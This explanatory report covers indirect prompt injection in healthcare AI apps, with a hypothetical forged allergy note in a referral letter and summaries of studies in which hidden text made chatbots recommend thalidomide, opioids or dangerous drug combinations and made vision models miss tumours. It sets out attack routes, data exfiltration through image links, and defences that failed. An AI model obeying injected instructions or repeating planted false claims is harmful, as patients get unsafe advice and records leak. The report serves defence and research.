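# Indirect prompt injection in healthcare apps: unsafe medical advice and leaked patient records

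## How outside text can steer the AI in a health app

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a language model, an AI system that reads text (and often images) and writes a reply. The attacker places text where the model will read it, to make the model do or say what the attacker wants. Health apps and clinical software give attackers many places to put such text because so much of what they read comes from outside, such as referral letters, scans, patients' messages, guidelines and old notes. A successful attack can produce unsafe medical advice or leak patients' private records.

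In a hypothetical case, a woman is due for a hip operation, and her clinic has an app that prepares patients' papers. She uploads a PDF of her family doctor's referral letter. Someone who handled the file between the doctor and her phone has added a sentence saying that recent tests ruled out her old penicillin allergy, though she is still allergic. The app summarises the letter, and the surgeon reads the summary on the morning of the operation.

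### What the model reads

Everything the model reads before it answers makes up its context. The app assembles this for each request, roughly as follows:

1. The system prompt, meaning the developer's standing instructions. Here they might tell the model to summarise letters for the surgical team, to put allergies and current medicines first, and to offer no diagnosis.
2. The user's message, together with whatever text the app has pulled out of the uploaded PDF.
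3. Parts of the patient's electronic health record, the digital file in which a care provider keeps notes, results, medicines and letters.
4. Documents that the app fetches so that the model can base its answer on them, such as the hospital's guideline on antibiotics before joint surgery. This step goes by the name of retrieval.
5. Tool results. A model that can act through tools, for example by searching a record or sending a message, is an agent, and whatever a tool returns goes into the context as well.

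The developer wrote the first item on the list and perhaps none of the others. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes, "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens". A token is a word or a fragment of one.

### Why there is no firm line between instructions and data

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, including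 both the developer's instructions and a stranger's letter.

Most systems label each stretch of text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and the companies that make models train them to give some labels more authority than others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models represent these labels internally. The researchers trained small classifiers on the models' internal activity, using identical web text under five different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then put a short conversation about gardening entirely under the user's label. In the open model gpt-oss-20b, passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, which shows that style had overridden the label. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks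 succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

Models can confuse pasted text with the user's own words even when nobody is attacking. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) asked 20 models to edit a pasted passage with a stray remark from the user typed below it. Every model sometimes worked the remark into the edited passage: Claude Opus 4.8 in 19% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 29%, and GPT-5.6-sol in 32%. Putting markers around the pasted text cut those rates to 2%, 3% and 12%, and adding an instruction to leave out anything outside the markers cut all three to zero. These results are encouraging for app developers, though the remarks were harmless and contained no requests. Markers also would not help the woman with the letter, because the false sentence is part of the letter and would be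 inside them.

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and David C expects much the same. Newer models ignore many injected instructions, but an app's developer cannot rely on this the way a database programmer can rely on queries that keep commands separate from data.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and two neighbours

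Direct injection is prompt injection typed by the person using the system. For example, a visitor to a clinic's chatbot might tell it to ignore its developer's instructions and list other patients' diagnoses. In indirect injection, someone else places the instructions in material that the system reads while serving an unsuspecting user, such as the woman with the letter. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), makes the same distinction and adds that in many cases the user is the one harmed.

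In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full description of indirect prompt injection. Until then, people had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues built mock applications on GPT-4 with tools for searching, reading email and keeping notes. They also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat by hiding instructions in web pages on their own machines, and it followed instructions that it would have rejected in the chat window. The paper gives worked examples but no success rates, and the models it tested are long out of date. Its account of attack routes and harms has held up better, and NIST's account, published two years later, follows it closely.

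Two neighbouring problems often get mixed up with injection. In jailbreaking, a user talks a model out of its own safety rules, for instance by presenting a request for dangerous medical advice as fiction. The user wants the forbidden answer, and no third party need come into it. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss injection as somebody else's embarrassment. (The border is not tidy. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, treat jailbreaking as a related but distinct attack, while NIST lists it among the techniques that an indirect injection can use.)

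The other related attack, poisoning of training data, happens before anyone uses the model. Somebody plants false material in the text the model learns from, and every app built on the model inherits the fault. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation in 0.001% of the training tokens made a model more likely to write harmful medical text. Injection leaves the model unchanged, so removing the letter from the context also removes its effect, unless something has saved it.

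### Where an outsider can add text

Greshake and colleagues sorted the routes by how the text travels. It can lie in wait until a search fetches it, an attacker can send it, or users can carry it in themselves after copying it from somewhere. For a health app, that gives a map like this:

| Entry point | Who can write there | How the text reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Referral and discharge letters | Anyone who drafts, edits or forwards them | The patient uploads the letter, or the record system imports it |
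| PDFs and other files | Anyone who handles the file | Software extracts the text, including text too faint or small for a person to see |
| Scans and photographs | Anyone who can alter the image | The model reads words in the picture |
| Portal messages and email | Anyone with an account or the address | The app reads the inbox to sort or answer it |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and often its commenters | A search tool returns the page |
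| Guideline stores | Anyone who can add or edit a document | Retrieval picks the document as relevant |
| Browser add-ons and connecting software | Whoever wrote the add-on or has taken it over | The code changes the patient's message on its way to the model |

The last row doesn't fit the definitions neatly. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated browser code that adds hidden text to what a patient types. The model receives that text as the patient's own words, which resembles direct injection, but the attack counts as indirect because the patient did not write the text and cannot see it.

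Some of these sources look more trustworthy than others, and a system can restrict what the doubtful ones can trigger. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) sort injections along nine dimensions in *The Devil is in the Context*. They point out that untrusted sources may hold information the task needs, so shutting them out makes the system worse at its job. Referral is an extreme case, since the whole purpose of the letter is to bring in outside information. Chang and colleagues also distinguish text that a person inspecting the source can see from text that only the model receives. If the added sentence is in white text on a white page, the woman could read her letter twice without seeing it.

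The summary can also carry outside text to other models. Once the surgical team files it, the sentence about penicillin becomes part of the hospital's own record, and the next model to read that record treats it as a note from hospital staff. Chang and colleagues describe an equivalent problem in assistants with long-term memory, which can store a rule planted by an untrusted source and later treat it as trusted guidance.

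### What each harm requires

An injected sentence can lead to unsafe advice even when the app has no tools or internet connection. In the example, the app includes the letter's sentence in its summary, the surgeon believes it, and someone gives the patient the wrong intravenous antibiotic. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to summarise search results wrongly, and they named medicine among the fields where the same attack on a document-reading assistant would be a concern.

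Data theft needs more. The technical word is exfiltration, moving private data out of a system to someone not entitled to it, and Willison lists three things that must be present together:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to send data out.

The surgical app meets the first condition because it reads the woman's record, and the second because it reads the letter. If the app can only show plain text to the surgical team, an order in the letter to gather her history and send it elsewhere will fail, because the app has no way to send it. The app meets the third condition if it can also send messages, open web pages, or show pictures from the internet in its replies. To load a picture, the app must contact the server that holds it, and the web address it requests can have private data added to the end. According to Willison, even a link for the user to click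 is enough. A developer can therefore meet the third condition without ever deciding to let the app send anything.

The first condition is also easier to meet than it looks, because the private data can come from the conversation itself. In one demonstration by Greshake and colleagues, the injected text got the assistant to coax the user into revealing their real name, which could then be passed on inside a web address.

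Removing any one of the three stops the theft. It doesn't prevent the penicillin error, because the false sentence can cause harm without being sent outside the system.

### Orders and false claims

The injected text so far has taken two forms. One is an instruction to the model, such as to leave out the allergy or send the record somewhere. The other, the sentence about penicillin, is a false clinical claim written like part of a referral letter, with no instruction in it. The model is doing what the developer asked when it includes that claim in the summary.

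It is hard to tell which instructions in a document an assistant should follow. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that asks the reader to send the finished report to a certain address. The assistant should treat that line as content if the user wants a summary, but as a legitimate command if the user has asked it to carry out the document's instructions. Medical letters often ask the next doctor to repeat a blood test or stop a medicine before surgery, so a filter that removed every instruction would remove ones the doctor needs. However, instructions addressed to the software are unusual in a medical letter, and models have become fairly good at noticing them.

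False claims lack even that oddity, and the evidence so far suggests that they get through more often than injected commands. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, ran 3,000 trials in which five models turned industrial paperwork, such as safety data sheets and inspection notes, into standard forms. With a Claude Sonnet model, injected commands to override the original task never worked, while falsified facts reached the output in 45% of trials. With the older GPT-4o, the commands worked in 30% of trials and the falsified facts got through in all of them. These were not medical documents, and the falsifying texts told the model that a detail was wrong and needed changing, which is still partly an order. A small agent test in *ClawSafety* (2026) separated commands from claims more clearly. Two injections phrased as commands triggered the model's defences every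 time, while one phrased as a statement that two items did not match never did.

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts containing health misinformation, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*. For some prompts, they inserted a single false recommendation into real discharge notes. One altered note advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, according to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026). Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reported that the models accepted errors in discharge notes more often than errors in social media conversations, which is a concern for apps that read doctors' letters.

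Real attackers appear to have moved in this direction. OpenAI wrote in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective attacks it now sees resemble social engineering, which deceives people with plausible stories, more than blunt commands. Catching them with a filter is "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie or misinformation", and the filter often lacks the context needed to judge.

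A forged letter can also mislead a human reader, but the app makes the problem worse. It can pick up a sentence that no human reader would have seen, and it rewrites that sentence in the same style as the rest of the summary, which removes clues such as an odd typeface or an abrupt change of tone. Perfectly separating instructions from data would not help, because the sentence about penicillin is data that the app is supposed to use. The remaining clue is in the woman's health record, which still lists the allergy. Whether the surgeon learns of the conflict depends on whether the app put that part of the record into the context and whether the developer had the model compare it with the letter.

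## Altered patient messages that led chatbots to recommend dangerous drugs

A patient who uploads a referral letter at least knows that somebody else wrote it. She has no such warning if software on her own device adds to her question after she presses send. Lee and colleagues, a South Korean team led from Asan Medical Center and Inha University Hospital, simulated attacks of this kind between January and October 2025 and published the results in JAMA Network Open that December. The altered messages produced unsafe recommendations in 102 of 108 conversations. (The patients were scripts and nobody took any of the drugs, although the OECD's *Medical AI Chatbots Vulnerable to Prompt Injection Attacks, Risking Harmful Advice*, an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI harms, labels the experiment an "AI Incident" with physical injury.)

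### The twelve conversations

Lee and colleagues wrote 12 scenarios, each pairing a patient's condition with a product that would be wrong for it. Five clinicians on the team agreed on a harm level for each scenario based on the likely consequences, whether a patient could recover from them, and official warnings about the drug.

| Harm level | Patient's condition and the product promoted | Strategy |
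|---|---|---|
| Moderate (3 scenarios) | Diabetes, high blood pressure, or an infection in pregnancy: red ginseng | Fitting the advice to the patient |
| High (4 scenarios) | Cancer treatment, or blood in the stool: red ginseng. Severe cough, with or without fever: oxycodone | Fitting the advice to the patient |
| Extremely high (5 scenarios) | Tension headache, or dental pain: oxycodone. Depression treated with a monoamine oxidase inhibitor: meperidine. Nausea in pregnancy: thalidomide. Another pregnancy: methotrexate with ginseng | Inventing evidence |

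Red ginseng is a herbal remedy, and its main danger in the moderate scenarios is that it delays proper treatment. Oxycodone is an addictive opioid painkiller. Meperidine, another opioid, can cause a fatal reaction in someone taking a monoamine oxidase inhibitor, an older type of antidepressant. Methotrexate and thalidomide both harm a fetus. Doctors prescribed thalidomide for morning sickness in the 1950s and 1960s, and it caused birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. The text that models learn from probably covers this danger as well as almost any fact about drugs, so getting a model to recommend thalidomide is a demanding test for an attacker.

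Every conversation had six turns: the complaint, an assessment, a request for treatment, the main recommendation, a question about safety, and follow-up advice. In the attacked conversations, a program added text to the patient's message at turn 3, before the message reached the model. By then the conversation included details about the patient, and the model was about to make a recommendation. The researchers tested three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They ran each scenario on each model three times with the added text and three times without it, for a total of 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls. Health services with tight budgets commonly use models of this kind.

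The added text took one of two approaches. In seven scenarios, it used details of the patient's case to make the product sound suitable for that person. This works best for products that could plausibly be recommended, such as red ginseng, which has some weak evidence behind it, and opioids, which do relieve pain. In the five most dangerous scenarios, the text cited fake meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many trials) or extracts from nonexistent guidelines, and credited them to reputable sources. According to Lee and colleagues, tailoring the advice to the patient was often not enough to make models recommend drugs like thalidomide. Because they used invented evidence in all the extremely harmful scenarios and no others, their results cannot show which approach works better, or whether models follow the added text less often as the danger rises.

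The researchers withheld the attack texts, apart from a redacted template for thalidomide. Laura Hagopian, an emergency physician who discussed the supplement on the podcast Code & Cure's *When Safety Slips*, estimated that about three-quarters of the template was redacted. She also described the scripted patient as an insistent woman who has been in hospital, has tried several standard drugs without success, and will listen to anything, even if it is experimental or controversial. Such a patient is believable and makes a cautious answer harder to give.

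### What the models recommended

Lee and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model recommended the unsafe product at turn 4. Attacks succeeded in all 36 conversations with GPT-4o-mini, all 36 with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and 30 of 36 with Claude 3 Haiku, an overall success rate of 94.4%. Without the added text, the models gave unsafe recommendations in 4 of 108 conversations. The breakdown by scenario type shows only one, and the paper does not explain the difference. Either count is too low for the patients' pleading to account for the attacks' success.

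The attacks had a high success rate even without the category that the paper calls ginseng recommendations. All 45 attacks in that category worked, accounting for 45 of the 102 successes, but advising a person with diabetes to take a herbal remedy is much less serious than recommending thalidomide to a pregnant woman. Of the other 63 attacks, 57 succeeded, or 90%.

The unsafe advice was less stable than it first looked. By turn 6, after the question about safety, it persisted in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations:

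| Model | Unsafe recommendation at turn 4 | Still present at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

A question about safety therefore seems to have helped with Claude 3 Haiku and done little with the other two. Ginseng advice persisted most often, in 41 of 45 conversations, while opioid advice persisted in 18 of 36. The opioid figure somewhat overstates the attack's effect, because the models also made mildly inappropriate recommendations at turn 6 in 10 of the 36 opioid controls, which had no attack. A January 2026 press release, Asan Medical Center's *Most Commercial AI Systems Compromised by Malicious Attacks*, incorrectly put persistence above 80% in all three models; for Claude 3 Haiku it was 39% (14 of 36).

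### A swap in the harm levels

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 91.7% for extremely harmful scenarios. According to its results section, 33 of 36 attacks succeeded at the extremely high level of harm, 42 of 45 at the high level and 27 of 27 at the moderate level. The totals for the top two levels do not match the list of scenarios, because five extremely harmful scenarios, run three times on each of three models, make 45 attacks, and four high-harm scenarios make 36.

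In the text, Lee and colleagues evidently swapped the success rates for the extremely harmful and high-harm groups. All six failed attacks involved Claude 3 Haiku. It refused to recommend thalidomide three times, and thalidomide belongs to the extremely harmful group, so attacks in that group succeeded 42 times out of 45 (93.3%). The other three failures came in the two scenarios where a patient with a cough was to receive oxycodone. Those scenarios belong to the high-harm group, where attacks succeeded 33 times out of 36 (91.7%).

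The correction is small and makes the most dangerous group look slightly worse. Asan Medical Center repeated the error in the press release, and in November 2026 *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues) still quoted 91.7% for the most harmful conversations.

Lee and colleagues write that Claude 3 Haiku resisted other drugs in thalidomide's category, which the US Food and Drug Administration used for drugs that should never be taken in pregnancy. Methotrexate was also in that category, but the six failed attacks all came from other scenarios. The methotrexate attack must therefore have succeeded all three times, unless the researchers also counted as successes answers that recommended only the accompanying ginseng. They suggest that the model's defences may include a filter for particular words. A filter that recognised "thalidomide" but missed "methotrexate"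 would fit these results, though three runs of each scenario are weak evidence.

### Thalidomide and the flagship models

Small, cheap models might be especially easy to attack, so in October 2025 the team tried the thalidomide scenario on three leading models of the time. This test followed the browser attack more closely, with simulated code in the patient's browser putting hidden text in front of her first message. The conversation then ran to turn 4. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide in 5 of 5 runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in 4 of 5. None of the three recommended it in five control runs.

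Five runs are enough to show that the attack works. If the hidden text had made no difference to GPT-5 and five unsafe answers had fallen at random among its ten runs, the chance of all five being in the attacked group would be 1 in 252.

Five runs per model are too few to show how often the attack works. For 5 successes in 5 runs, the exact 95% confidence interval is about 48% to 100%. The lower end is the true success rate at which five straight successes would occur in only about 1 of 40 such tests (0.48⁵ ≈ 0.025). For Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 4 of 5, the interval is about 28% to 99%, so these results don't justify ranking the three models.

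These intervals are wide, but they reflect only the variation between repeats of the same conversation. They don't account for other drugs, patients or wordings, and the team had refined its text for this test. The main experiment has the same problem to a lesser degree, because its 108 attacks are 12 scripts run nine times each.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro referred to the false material in their first reply every time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet first mentioned it at turn 2 or 3 in its four unsafe runs, and in the remaining run it took up the material and then corrected itself. The older Claude 3 Haiku had refused to recommend thalidomide every time, but this doesn't show that the newer model is weaker. The two received different texts at different points in the conversation, and the team reports no test of Claude 3 Haiku with the refined version.

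Lee and colleagues argue that regulators neglect such attacks and conclude that putting medical chatbots in front of patients "remains premature". Their study gives limited support for that broad conclusion because it tested general-purpose models on scripted patients, without a clinician or a finished medical app. It clearly shows, however, that in late 2025 a block of hidden text could get a leading model to recommend a notoriously dangerous drug to a pregnant woman.

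### An attacker inside the browser

A browser add-on that can rewrite a patient's outgoing message may also be able to rewrite the reply on her screen. If the chatbot refused to recommend thalidomide, the add-on could replace the refusal with a recommendation before she read it. Improving the model would not prevent this, so defences would need to keep hostile code out of the browser.

This is a serious objection to treating the browser scenario as a reason to worry about models in particular. Lee and colleagues call the attack route conceptual, and they simulated it without compromising a real add-on.

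This objection is weaker against other routes, because plenty of software handles only what goes into a model. A plug-in might fetch articles to accompany the patient's question, or middleware (software that connects one program to another) might assemble the context and pass it on. Someone who took over either could add false evidence without altering the reply itself. Lee and colleagues also mention altered responses from programming interfaces, and the objection applies to only some of these. An attacker who changes the model's own response already controls the advice, but one who changes the response from, say, a drug database that the app consults still needs the model to use the false information in its answer.

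The experiment also measures whether the model follows the added text once it is in the context, regardless of whether the browser or other software put it there. This only partly answers the objection, though, because the text arrived inside the patient's own message.

The 94% figure can't be assumed to hold for text placed in a referral letter or on a web page. The same text might have less effect there, because models usually treat a user's words as more authoritative than a document's, or more effect if a doctor's letter makes a false claim more believable.

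### Malicious instructions in the system prompt

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, Nature Communications, October 2025) considers an attacker in a stronger position. A patient or doctor uses a medical assistant that a third party has built on a commercial model, and whoever controls the assistant's system prompt can add a harmful instruction that users never see. *Assessing the system instruction vulnerabilities of large language models* suggests this could happen. It describes tests that used system-level instructions to covertly create health-disinformation chatbots, and it also found OpenAI's GPT Store open to similar misuse.

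Yang and colleagues took real discharge notes from a US hospital, shortened them with GPT-4, and tested the models on about 200 of them. They added instructions to advise against a Covid-19 vaccine, prescribe ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin (a combination that can cause serious bleeding), or order unnecessary scans.

| Recommendation | GPT-4, before and after | GPT-4o, before and after |
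|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine | 100% to 4% | 88% to 6% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% to 81% | 1% to 61% |
| MRI scan | 25% to 89% | 30% to 94% |

These rates are based on 200 patients, so they are much more precise than the flagship results for thalidomide. The 95% interval for GPT-4o's 61%, for example, runs from 54% to 68%. One medical model, PMC-Llama 13B, recommended the drug combination in only 11% of attacked cases, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its poor grasp of instructions. The vaccine attack also worked less well with GPT-4 on published case summaries. Its instruction cited the patient's current illness as a reason to avoid the vaccine, but many of those summaries followed patients to the end of treatment.

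The two studies measure different failures. To resist the attack in Yang and colleagues' study, a model would have had to disobey its developer's standing instructions, which models should normally follow. The models in Lee and colleagues' study could have rejected the false material without disobeying a developer, because it reached them in a patient's message.

### Evidence from newer models

All six models that Lee and colleagues tested are now old. By July 2026, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) cited the launches of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on 2026 models, and an exact repeat would be difficult for outsiders because the attack texts were withheld. Three related studies give some idea of what a repeat might show.

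*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added a single false sentence supporting a wrong answer to multiple-choice medical questions. The sentence succeeded if a model that had answered correctly switched to a wrong answer. The average success rate across 11 model set-ups was 51.5%. In the models' higher reasoning settings, the rate was 36% for GPT-5.4, 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 65% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claims presented as coming from a guideline or clinical document succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 18.5% for claims presented as the patient's own belief. Official-sounding falsehoods still worked in 2026, although answering exam questions differs considerably from advising patients.

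*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested which harmful steps models repeated when given a misguided colleague's plan for difficult hospital cases. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. Most of the models repeated fewer steps as the potential harm rose. Lee and colleagues' experiment could not have isolated this pattern because of its design.

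*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest rates, from 1.2 million trials on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In these trials, the user openly made a false medical claim, sometimes citing invented sources. When the claim came in the first message, the models sided with it 2% of the time if the user cited no sources and 3% if the user cited several. When the user made the claim to challenge an answer the model had already given, citing invented sources lowered the rate from 8.7% to 5.7%.

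The attacks differed, which may explain the gap between these figures and Lee and colleagues' 94%. Ping and colleagues' users stated a belief and cited something to support it, much like the patient-framed claims that also did poorly in Zhou and colleagues' test. Lee and colleagues combined hidden instructions with text tailored to the case, and in the thalidomide scenario the patient was begging for any treatment. An invented citation alone probably explains little of their success rate. Finding out which element mattered would take an experiment that adds them one at a time.

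## Hidden text in medical images

An attacker can also put text in an image, and a model asked only to describe the image may follow that text as an instruction. In February 2025, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues published *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, the first quantitative study of prompt injection in medicine. They tested vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. All the models were from 2024 and have since been superseded.

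### How an outside scan reaches the model

Scanners and hospital archives exchange images in a format called DICOM. A DICOM file contains the picture and a header, a long list of metadata fields such as the patient's name, the referring doctor, the type of scan and clinical notes.

Hospitals receive many medical images from elsewhere. Clusmann and colleagues describe a route in which an outside radiologist supplies the images on an unprotected disc or through a server, and the hospital then sends them to another company's model. Someone could add hidden text at either stage.

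Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, scanned the internet and found 3,979 medical imaging (DICOM) services that accepted unencrypted connections without checking who was connecting. Such services typically let anyone who connects store files as well as fetch them. For ethical reasons, the team did not try this, and the figure does not measure how many scans have been altered.

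An attacker who can add hidden text to a medical image could change the anatomy it shows instead. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues altered DICOM images to add or remove signs of lung cancer, according to *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026). Adding text takes much less skill, but a radiologist can still see the tumour. Hidden text is therefore most dangerous when no specialist looks at the image, such as when a patient uploads it to a chatbot.

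A model receives an image as numbers, so it can read text that a person overlooks. Letters slightly lighter than the black border of a scan look like empty space on a monitor, but their pixel values differ from the background. Someone looking for a tumour can easily miss tiny letters in a corner. Metadata may not appear on the screen at all, and AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* warns that DICOM headers could carry instructions to a model. Those instructions reach the model only if the software passes the header on, and some software sends just the picture.

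### Eighteen images of cancer

Clusmann and colleagues used images from 18 patients with confirmed, easily visible cancers. They included three images of each of six kinds: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy pictures of the digestive tract, and microscope slides. They asked each model to describe the image and fill in a short template. The injected text was an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy.

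They put this text in the typed request, in the image itself, or in another image shown just before it. Inside an image, the text was large and clear, close in colour to the background, or very small. They ran each combination three times and report 594 attacks in total.

A physician checked whether each answer mentioned the tumour. The lesion miss rate is the share of answers that did not. The physician counted an answer as harmless if it mentioned that the model was leaving out a finding because of an instruction.

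| Model | Lesion miss rate without injection | Lesion miss rate with injection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The attack success rate here is the miss rate with injection minus the miss rate without it, since the attack is not to blame for tumours that a model would have missed anyway. (For Claude 3 Opus the subtraction gives 35%, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

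This measure makes weak models look more resistant than they are, because an attack can only remove correct detections. Reka Core found 59% of tumours in clean images and lost 51 percentage points, while GPT-4o found 78% and lost 67. Both lost about 86% of their detections, although their attack success rates are far apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost about 48% of its detections.

Making the text faint did little to weaken the attack on GPT-4o or Reka Core. Claude 3 Opus, however, had a miss rate of 69% with clear text and 14% with faint text. That 14% is below its miss rate on clean images, so the model probably couldn't read the faint text. If so, a model that is better at reading faint text could be easier to attack this way.

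The researchers then tried two defences, separately and together. One was a sentence reminding the model to behave ethically as a medical AI. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this cut the share of attacked cases in which the model reported nothing wrong from 64.8% (35 of 54) to 27.8% (15 of 54). These figures include tumours the model would have missed without an attack. It missed 17% in clean images, so the reminder seems to have removed most of the attack's effect. The reminder did not work for the other three models.

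The other defence used a second copy of the model as a supervisor. It checked the image for malicious content, then either repeated the first answer or wrote its own. This also failed for the other three models, perhaps because the supervisor read the same injected text.

The test conditions differed from those in a hospital. Each model saw a single slice of a CT or MRI scan, whereas a radiologist would scroll through the whole series. The models were general-purpose, and the prompt only asked them to describe the image, without giving a clinical question or warning them about stray text. A finished product might improve on both the model and the prompt.

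Every image also showed a cancer, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms. *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models* (Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) measured them with ten models and 600 brain MRI studies. When the image contained a visible false radiology report, every model reported a tumour in every healthy brain. When people could not perceive the added text, the median false-positive rate was 84%, compared with about 41% for clean images. Defensive instructions lowered the 84% rate only to 67%.

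### Labels that nobody meant as an attack

Pathologists often write on glass slides, for example to record how many lymph nodes contain cancer. *A pen mark is all you need* (Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues) checked at least 100 random cases at each of five German institutes. On average, 30% of cases included a marked slide, and two-thirds of the marked slides had readable text.

The team then added true or false handwritten labels to slides and tested Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. With false labels, all three scored 0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had identified the mutation type in 93% of unlabelled thyroid cancer slides, so a false label can mislead even a model that does well on the task. Accuracy was between 0% and 9% when slides of ovarian cancer carried the logo of an invented prostate cancer centre, or the reverse. Telling the models to look only at the tissue and ignore labels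 made no significant difference.

Like the sentence about penicillin in the referral letter, the false labels made false claims but gave the model no instructions.

True labels raised accuracy to between 84% and 100%, so a hospital that tested a model on marked slides could badly overestimate the model's ability. EKFZ for Digital Health's *Potential weakness of popular AI models*, a statement from one of the research centres involved, suggests that models trained specially for pathology would be less easily misled, but the study did not test any.

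Scans often carry labels for the patient's position or the side of the body, which a doctor may need, so removing all text from images would be too crude. *MedQA-MM* (2026), which is about hidden clues in medical test questions, recommends stripping file names and similar metadata but keeping any overlay needed to interpret the image safely.

### Whether newer models do better

The evidence on newer models is mixed, and none of the later studies described here repeats the 2025 experiment on them. The closest comparison within one family of models is in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), which added false status messages, such as one reporting no bleeding, to 100 short videos of operations and colonoscopies. With the message on screen throughout, accuracy fell from 74% to 22% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 80%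 to 50% for the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Inconspicuous messages also had an effect. On videos that showed bleeding, OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 80% to 50% when the false message imitated an ordinary equipment readout, which a surgical team might not question. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 100% to 93% in that test.

Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes pointed out that the message did not fit the video, but a model that notices a falsehood can still accept it later. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had users dispute four open models' correct answers about medical images, sometimes using a forged prescription as support. In 28% of the conversations with a prescription, the model rejected the forgery and kept its correct answer, but in 40% of those it abandoned that answer later in the conversation.

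The worst results for recent models come from *AI in Dermato-Oncology* (2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 in April 2026. The researchers took 52 close-up images of moles and melanomas and added a one-word wrong diagnosis in small print in a corner, in the file's metadata, or both. Accuracy fell from about 60% to between 0% and 1.9%. Asking again would rarely have exposed the error, because the models repeated the same wrong answer at least 98% of the time. Their average stated confidence did not fall either.

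This was a worst case, since the attacker had to know each diagnosis to reverse it. The models were also poor at the task even without the attack, given that guessing would have scored 50%. The word worked just as well when it appeared only in the metadata, but the researchers used the companies' public websites and did not establish which metadata fields reached the models, or how. Other apps may handle files differently.

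False radiology reports can mislead recent models too. In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chest X-rays with text that a radiologist had rewritten to suggest a plausible wrong finding. They counted only the X-rays that a model had read correctly without the text. On average, a misleading earlier report changed the model's answer for 61% of these X-rays and a misleading draft note changed it for 78%, mostly to the finding the text suggested.

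Some of those changes were probably noise. The models had chosen correctly from 12 options only 8% to 36% of the time, so some of their right answers were lucky guesses. Even truthful additions changed 29% of the right answers.

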